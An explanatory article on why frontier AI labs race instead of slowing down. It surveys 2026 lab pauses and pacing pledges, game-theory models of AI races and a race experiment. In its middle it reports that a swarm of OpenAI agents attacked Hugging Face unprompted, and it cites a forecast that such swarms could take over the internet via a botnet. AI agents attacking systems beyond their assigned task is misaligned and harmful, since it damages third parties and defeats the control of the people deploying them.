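# Fear of falling behind a rival as a reason AI labs do not slow down

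## What would slowing down mean, and which labs would have to do it?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In 2026 the heads of several such labs said publicly that AI development should slow down, and most added that rivals would overtake a lab that slowed down alone. In this debate, a slowdown is any deliberate delay in the training, internal use or release of more capable models, and a pause is a temporary halt to that work. How seriously to take the fear of rivals depends partly on how close the labs are in capability and partly on what a lab would be delaying.

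### The five labs

Five American companies matter most. Anthropic took first place in November 2026 when its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited measure of model capability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, moved into second place on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, followed with Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. In a separate ranking by blind user votes for the week of 16 to 22 November, Google DeepMind's models filled the first three places and Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth. SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, had no model in the top ten.

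That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI had no model in the top ten by user votes either, and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly account of the ranking, warns that the votes reflect users' taste rather than the models' ability. The scores are also close, with ten points separating fourth place from tenth and error margins of three to nine points on each model.

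A lab's lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Nobody measures it exactly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the passage on the forum LessWrong. Amodei is an interested party, and index points don't convert neatly into months, but the narrow spread of index scores is at least consistent with his estimate.

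### What a lab can slow

The mildest measure is to delay a release. The lab withholds a trained model from customers while staff run more safety tests, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model from February to June 2026. The lab loses sales, but its researchers can usually keep using the model, including to build the next one, so capabilities inside the company keep growing. For that reason, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, does not count longer release delays as pacing.

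Delaying a training run is a more fundamental way to slow down, because the more capable model then exists later. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Suppose a lab leads by three months and its closest rival continues at the same speed. A six-week delay would cut the lead roughly in half, and a three-month delay would eliminate it. This is the simplest form of the fear, and it assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's.

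A lab can also limit the use of AI to build its successor. Labs now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. If better models speed up research, and faster research yields better models, the loop may accelerate by itself, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait after it trains any model that "advances the frontier", during which its staff will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that work on safety, security and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) is exempt. The wait causes almost no delay if the new model speeds up research only a little more than the old one did, but it could cause a long one if each generation multiplies the speed of the work. ChinaTalk groups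 limits of this kind with limits on computing power, since both restrict what goes into making a model rather than when it is released.

A lab could also stop for a time, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, presents the pause as a choice made for safety and security work. Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to all AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls it "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals, and the other two would still apply if every developer in the world stopped on the same day. Someone who opposed a pause only out of fear of rivals would want one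 that included everyone, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei never makes clear whether he would.

Amodei and others instead call for pacing the frontier, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the result as progress that stays rapid but is "slower than it otherwise could be".

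### Alone, on condition, or together

Labs can take any of these measures in three ways. In a unilateral slowdown, one lab slows down regardless of what its rivals do. In a conditional slowdown, a lab starts or continues slowing down only if named rivals do the same. In a coordinated slowdown, several labs slow down together under an agreement or a law.

A conditional slowdown needs no contract, but each lab must know what the others are doing. That is hard because training dates, unlike release dates, are not public. The newsletter Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for its pretraining or would see the new one. Conditions can also let a lab make a promise it is unlikely to have to keep. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival slowed as well, because it argued that some rival never would. A capable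 developer that declines to join a coordinated slowdown is called a holdout.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The leading labs kept training, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his AI company xAI four months later.

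By July 2026, employees of frontier companies had raised this concern in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people signed. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

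The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, so that the option would exist. They did not ask any lab to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks this restraint allowed people to sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene or doubted the most dire predictions. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

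According to a count from 28 July relayed by thezvi, 546 people signed from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10, 3 and 2 per cent of the staff each company has on LinkedIn. They include much of the scientific leadership, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Amodei. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, commenting that AI "is progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for". SpaceXAI was the one lab that thezvi found conspicuously missing.

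### Amodei's essay of 12 September

About six weeks later, Amodei went further than the employees had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and he gave two reasons.

One was the speed of AI progress. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI. Some outside evidence came later from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic in the autumn, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.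 The estimate covers one company and one sort of task, so it supports Amodei's claim about Anthropic better than his claim about the industry.

His other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast. He also insisted that the failure was not OpenAI's alone, since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

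The plan that followed has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access, who check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
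3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Common testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full pacing agreement or pause the hardest. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage if the speed limit slowed progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared it with the Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left deterrence intact.

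Until such an agreement exists, the American lead over China limits the second step. Amodei wrote that if American companies slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead, so he wants it to be as large as possible. He did not say how many months would be enough, and it is not clear that anyone knows. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* about asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer.

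### Why not in 2023?

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" when it was first proposed, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

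This argument makes sense for laboratory work, since pausing early has drawbacks and the time is more useful when there is something to study. It is weaker for institutional work. The 2023 letter also called for using the six months to develop shared safety protocols and regulation, neither of which required a model capable of deception. In July 2026 more than a thousand lab employees, including Amodei, wrote that the world still lacked the governance tools to pace AI. Some of the work on those tools could have begun three years earlier.

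### The replies, and the problem they left

Other lab leaders answered Amodei's essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, Musk quoted it on X with the words "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through. The account doesn't mention anyone from Meta.

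These endorsements differed greatly in how much they committed each lab to do. Musk promised nothing, and Hassabis approved a direction. Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators and said the company need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Evaluators do not slow development themselves, but they make it possible to check a slowdown, which is why Amodei put them first. The limits on speed come in the step that he said would require the whole industry. David Sacks, a former Trump official who thinks that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, noticed the gap between accepting evaluators and slowing down the same night, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government.

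OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down to some extent. OpenAI wrote in November that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. Both companies now ask for common rules, and a White House accord and several proposed laws are steps toward them. Nothing technical prevents any of these companies from slowing down tomorrow. Most of them say they want the field to go slower, but the two that have tried it say they cannot slow down much unless the others do too.

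## Why might a lab that fears disaster keep racing?

A lab that refuses to slow down alone may fear several different losses, and some of them justify racing better than others do.

### What a lab could lose

Money is the most obvious thing a lab could lose by slowing down. Customers can switch to whichever model is best, and investors and researchers can follow them. A lab needs all three to build its next model, so a three-month delay could set it back more than three months. But this fear is about falling behind rivals. If every lab slowed by the same amount, none would lose customers to another, although all would wait longer for the revenue from better models.

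A lab may also fear losing its influence over rules and norms. Governments have more reason to consult the companies with the most capable models, and other developers have more reason to copy those companies' safety practices. When Amodei called for pacing in September, three rivals replied within nine hours, which might not have happened if Anthropic had been two years behind. But a lab that wants influence for the sake of safety can keep it only by continuing the work it hopes to restrain, and racing achieves nothing for safety if the lab never uses that influence to slow anyone down.

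People who worry about catastrophe tend to give most weight to the fear that a less careful rival would otherwise build the decisive system, an AI so capable that whoever builds it, or the AI itself, determines what happens afterwards. In her Time magazine article *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), Katja Grace describes, and then disputes, the argument that if the safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may end up in charge of everyone's future. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most mental work) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes were near the frontier, so the survey is evidence that careless developers exist but not that they would win. Two labs can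 also each believe that the other is the careless one, and then both will race to stop the other from winning.

Public statements rarely separate these fears. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in *The AI Race*, an essay on a personal website. The remark could fit a company worried about sales or one worried about a reckless rival.

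### A game with two labs

An invented example shows when these fears make racing the better choice. Two labs each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or slow down.

- Leading is worth 100 to a lab and following is worth 20. A lab that races while the other slows will lead. Labs that make the same choice each lead half the time, so each can expect 60.
- The chance of a disaster is 20 per cent if both race, 15 per cent if one does and 5 per cent if neither does.
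- A disaster wipes out what both labs would have earned and costs each of them a further amount, L.

For example, if both labs race, each has an 80 per cent chance of earning an average of 60 and a 20 per cent chance of losing L, so its expected payoff is 48 − 0.20L. The table shows all four cases, with the result for L = 400 in brackets.

| The lab's choice | If the rival races | If the rival slows down |
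|---|---|---|
| Race | 48 − 0.20L (−32) | 85 − 0.15L (25) |
| Slow down | 17 − 0.15L (−43) | 57 − 0.05L (37) |

If the rival slows down, a lab that races expects to earn 28 more (85 instead of 57), but it raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which adds 0.10L to its expected loss. Racing is better as long as L is below 280. If the rival races, the lab expects to earn 31 more by racing too, and doing so raises the chance of disaster by only five points because the rival has already created most of the danger. Racing is then better as long as L is below 620.

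A lab should therefore race whatever its rival does if L is below 280. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. With L at 100, the labs get 28 each if both race and 52 each if both slow down. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a lab that is certain its rival will slow down gains even more by racing.

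When L is above 620, a lab should slow down even if its rival races. The lab still falls behind and loses money, but the smaller chance of disaster is worth more to it than what it loses.

Between 280 and 620, each lab should do whatever it expects the other to do. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. It is stable for both labs to slow down or for both to race, although both prefer the slowdown.

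At L = 400, the lab's best choice depends on the probability q that it assigns to the rival racing. Slowing down has an expected payoff of 37 − 80q and racing has one of 25 − 57q, so slowing down is better if q is below 12/23, or about 52 per cent. Fear of being overtaken can therefore decide the choice by itself. Even if two labs agree exactly about how bad a disaster would be, one that puts q at 40 per cent should slow down and one that puts it at 60 per cent should race. The fear can also be self-fulfilling, since two labs that each expect the other to race will both race, and each will get −32 instead of the 37 it would get if both slowed down.

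The break-even point rises quickly with the size of the loss, L. At L = 300, a lab should slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival races is below about 11 per cent. At L = 500, that threshold is 79 per cent.

L is hard to estimate for a real lab. It would be zero if a disaster cost the lab only the earnings at stake in this round. It would be larger if a disaster also ended all of the lab's later profits, and larger still if the lab's leaders cared about deaths and damage outside the company. Two executives could therefore agree on every probability in the example and still disagree about whether they faced a prisoner's dilemma.

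The example also assumes that the two labs are equally dangerous when racing alone. If one lab instead believed that its rival, racing alone, would bring a 19 per cent chance of disaster, joining the race would raise that chance by only one point. The loss from disaster at which the lab should slow down alone would then rise from 620 to 3,180. If it put the rival's risk at 20 per cent or more, no loss would be large enough, because its own racing would add no danger. By comparison, doubling the value of leading to 200 would raise the original threshold only to 1,420. Believing that a rival is careless can therefore do more to justify racing than a large increase in the value of leading. That is a reason to ask what evidence a lab has for this belief.

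### Which game are the labs playing?

The case for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the payoffs behind that view and then reject it. They argue that racing is not in the interest of a developer that properly counts the added risks, and that it makes rivals more likely to race too.

The two-lab game leaves out that last effect, because both labs choose at the same time. Suppose L is 400 and a lab puts the chance that its rival races at 60 per cent. If its own choice could not affect the rival, racing would have a slightly better expected payoff, at −9.2 against −11 for slowing down. But if the rival would see the slowdown and the chance of it racing fell to 40 per cent, the expected payoff from slowing down would rise to 5. Slowing down can influence the rival in this way only if the rival can observe it and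 has some wish to match it. In the prisoner's dilemma range a rival has no such wish, at least if the labs choose only once. A binding treaty would be an alternative, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called that "fanciful" in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes the passage.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh read the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

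That is a fair reading, but it doesn't settle which game the labs are in, because labs prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race in the prisoner's dilemma too. Hassabis's answer fits the stag hunt somewhat better, since he would apparently support a pause if he knew the others would join. Amodei's concern about enforcement matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab would gain by cheating.

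The same economists found a similar pattern in a model where firms can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum of one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, somewhere in between. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The economists sum up the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

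- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not.

The middle range has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls inside it. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows as well, both are safe permanently. If the rival never slows, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of starting profit instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing. The leader does better to race against such a rival, but trying to slow down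 lowers its payoff by only about 1.5 per cent.

The firms in this model care only about profit, but they can still have reason to hold back because a disaster would end all their future income. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Patience and faster safety research make pacing easier too.

### More teams and more enmity

Real races have more than two entrants, and rivals differ in how much they mind losing to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the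 AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), which leaves a 1 − μ/(en) chance of disaster. If μ/(en) is above one, teams choose complete safety.

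The paper also analyzes the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1, which means a team could make up for the largest possible gap in capability by abandoning all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
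| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every row, and lower enmity makes it less likely. Extra teams can reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

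In the model, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because the leader can work out how many precautions it can take and still win. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. If leads of a few months are as common as Amodei says, this is the most worrying part of the model for today's labs.

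The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on an arbitrary scale for capability and the assumption that a single winner ends the race. More recent work does support the result about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. A lab can therefore be sincere when it says it fears the technology and still hurry to build it.

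### When the lab behind takes the gamble

A lab may hope that a comfortable lead will let it slow down safely, but much depends on how the lab behind reacts. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this question with two states competing over a dangerous technology. Over time, the states move through three levels of knowledge about how to use it. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it knows how to build is the most likely to win the competition, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe. As before, the harm from losing to the rival measures enmity, and it is always smaller than the harm from a disaster.

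A state waits if it is far behind, with a system too crude to win, or if it doesn't much mind losing. The dangerous rival hates to lose and is close enough for a hasty deployment to have a real chance of success. It can't win by being careful, so it takes the risk. If it caught up, it would become more cautious, because it could get the same performance from a system it understood better. A close race is therefore safer than one with a clear leader when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but more dangerous when enmity is lower or the laggard is weaker, because a clear lead would then keep the laggard from competing.

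Stafford and colleagues found that a leader with a reckless rival will sometimes deploy early to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above that level the laggard can hold back, and above about 20 per cent the leader can too. Researchers who reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could make a disaster more likely overall. These figures describe the safest stable outcome in each case, and real rivals may do worse.

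The model concerns states with weapons, and American AI companies probably mind losing to each other less than hostile governments do. But a frontier lab that is a few months behind resembles the model's capable laggard. If the leader slows down just enough to give that lab hope, the lab might become more reckless for a while, though it might become less reckless if the leader lets it catch up completely.

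### What a lab can see of its rival

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that teams are safer if they know less about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, knowing more mostly makes teams safer. The results differ mainly because each team in *Racing to the Precipice* sets its safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut corners on safety, but no later chance to reward the rival for holding back.

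*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until one decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from developing the technology further, not from using what already exists. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm immediately sees what the other does, and both know their rival is rational, neither will go beyond a certain limit unless profits always outweigh the risk. A firm that stops at the limit knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both racing forever can become a stable outcome, and disaster is then certain in the long run.

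A firm that can see its rival's decisions may still keep racing if it doubts that the rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every stable outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, detecting a rival's decisions faster can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until the other has stopped.

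In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider models that a company has built but not released, and suppose that a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. However long or short the delay, pacing is unstable if the danger is low and stable if it is very high. In between, pacing can hold only if the delay is short enough. A lab lengthens this delay when it holds back a release but goes on using the model internally, as labs usually can. Holding back a release is the mildest way of slowing down, but it could therefore make it harder for rivals to slow down together, unless someone outside the lab can see what it has built.

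### How people behave in an experimental race

The models assume that players calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each played a company in a technology race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. An Unsafe choice also earned more immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe choice. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

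Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked losing everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The two researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

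The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. If a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 per cent. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after the opponent played Safe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But that result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply a slight effect in the opposite direction.

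Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When selection strongly favoured the more successful strategies, players who always chose Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, it was better to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. At 90 per cent, it was better to start with Safe and then copy. As in the two-lab game, greater risk made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

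Applying these results directly to the heads of AI companies would be a stretch. The participants were anonymous strangers who played for small sums, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. The finding about imitation came from a search through the data after the main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test it. Still, the finding fits the stag hunt better than a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which players would choose Unsafe whatever their opponents did.

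### Is there really a race?

All of these models assume that the winner gets something worth having. Grace (2026) questions this in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. AI companies say they are racing, and they are certainly going fast, but she thinks this doesn't show that going fast is in even their own selfish interest. In an ordinary arms race one side can pull ahead and win, but Grace argued in her earlier article that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

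In the two-lab game, this objection means that leading is not worth 100. If the leader could not control what it had built, leading might be worth no more than following. If both are worth 20, racing is the worse choice whatever the rival does, even with L at zero, because it adds danger and brings no benefit. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) also points out that people could try to prevent anyone from building such machines, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are, instead of trying to build a safe one before someone else builds a dangerous one.

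The objection is strong against racing to build a system that nobody can control, but weaker against the month-to-month race to release ordinary new models, which bring their makers customers. A lab could accept Grace's argument about the last step and still think each earlier step is worth taking, though it is hard to know which step is the last.

A lab can also be wrong about its rival. The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so he helped bring about Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about such weapons. The fear was reasonable, because scientists in Germany had been the first to split the atom. But in June 1942 the German government decided against a full-scale bomb programme, partly because the work would take too long to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this and went on. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the American project,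 learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He resigned, and was the only scientist on the project to leave for that reason.

Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked 70-hour weeks on how to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about forty.

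*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) describes how a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. In the two-lab game with L at 400, a lab makes the same mistake if it believes there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will race when the true chance is 30 per cent.

People can also underestimate a rival. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It was reasonable for Szilard to worry in 1939, when he had no way of checking Germany's progress, but the decision to carry on after 1944 is harder to defend.

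Defenders of racing reply that AI labs can check how close their rivals are. Anyone can test a rival's model on the day it comes out, whereas physicists in 1942 had no such way to measure a German reactor. In November 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were within five points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index, so a frontier lab that believed its American rivals were close behind would be right.

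But the mistakes about Germany and the Soviet Union were largely about what a rival had chosen to do, and only partly about what it could do. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles by 1961 than it did. Test scores show that several labs can overtake a leader that slows down, and the steady flow of new models shows that they have been competing hard. Neither shows how a rival would respond to a slowdown it could see. In the middle range of the two-lab game, a lab needs to know how its rival would respond, and a wrong guess does more harm when leads are short.

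## What happened when labs slowed down on their own in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026 without any agreement that bound their rivals. If a lab that slows down alone gets overtaken, their rivals should have gained on them. The delays are a poor test of this because each lasted only weeks and most followed accidents that several labs were having at about the same time. But unlike a mathematical model or an online game, they involved real companies, money and rivals.

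### OpenAI's pause in August

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a larger slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

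OpenAI ran smaller training jobs to check how its models behaved before committing to the large one. It also continued other research and work on customer products, Fortune (2026) reported. But many jobs involving Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment jobs.

The two reasons OpenAI gave were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI confirmed Astra's "Critical" rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

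OpenAI's two-week pause was narrower than some reports suggested. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* says the company paused "much of its model development", but OpenAI says it paused only reinforcement learning on models meant for release.

The length of the whole slowdown is harder to establish. OpenAI would not say when it had begun or when work would return to its usual pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian-language article that draws on the Guardian. Mia Glaese, who leads safety at OpenAI, said in August that things were very far from normal. Yet the hold on the largest run ended on 28 August, by OpenAI's account, and the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after it announced the pause. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI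 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that executives suggested the model might mark the arrival of AGI.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power it used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. DT Next's *High-wire act* put the company's revenue in April at $24 billion a year, a rate that brings in $4 million in about an hour and a half and $15 million in about five and a half hours. The estimate leaves out staff time and, more importantly, the training that did not happen.

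### Eleven days in September

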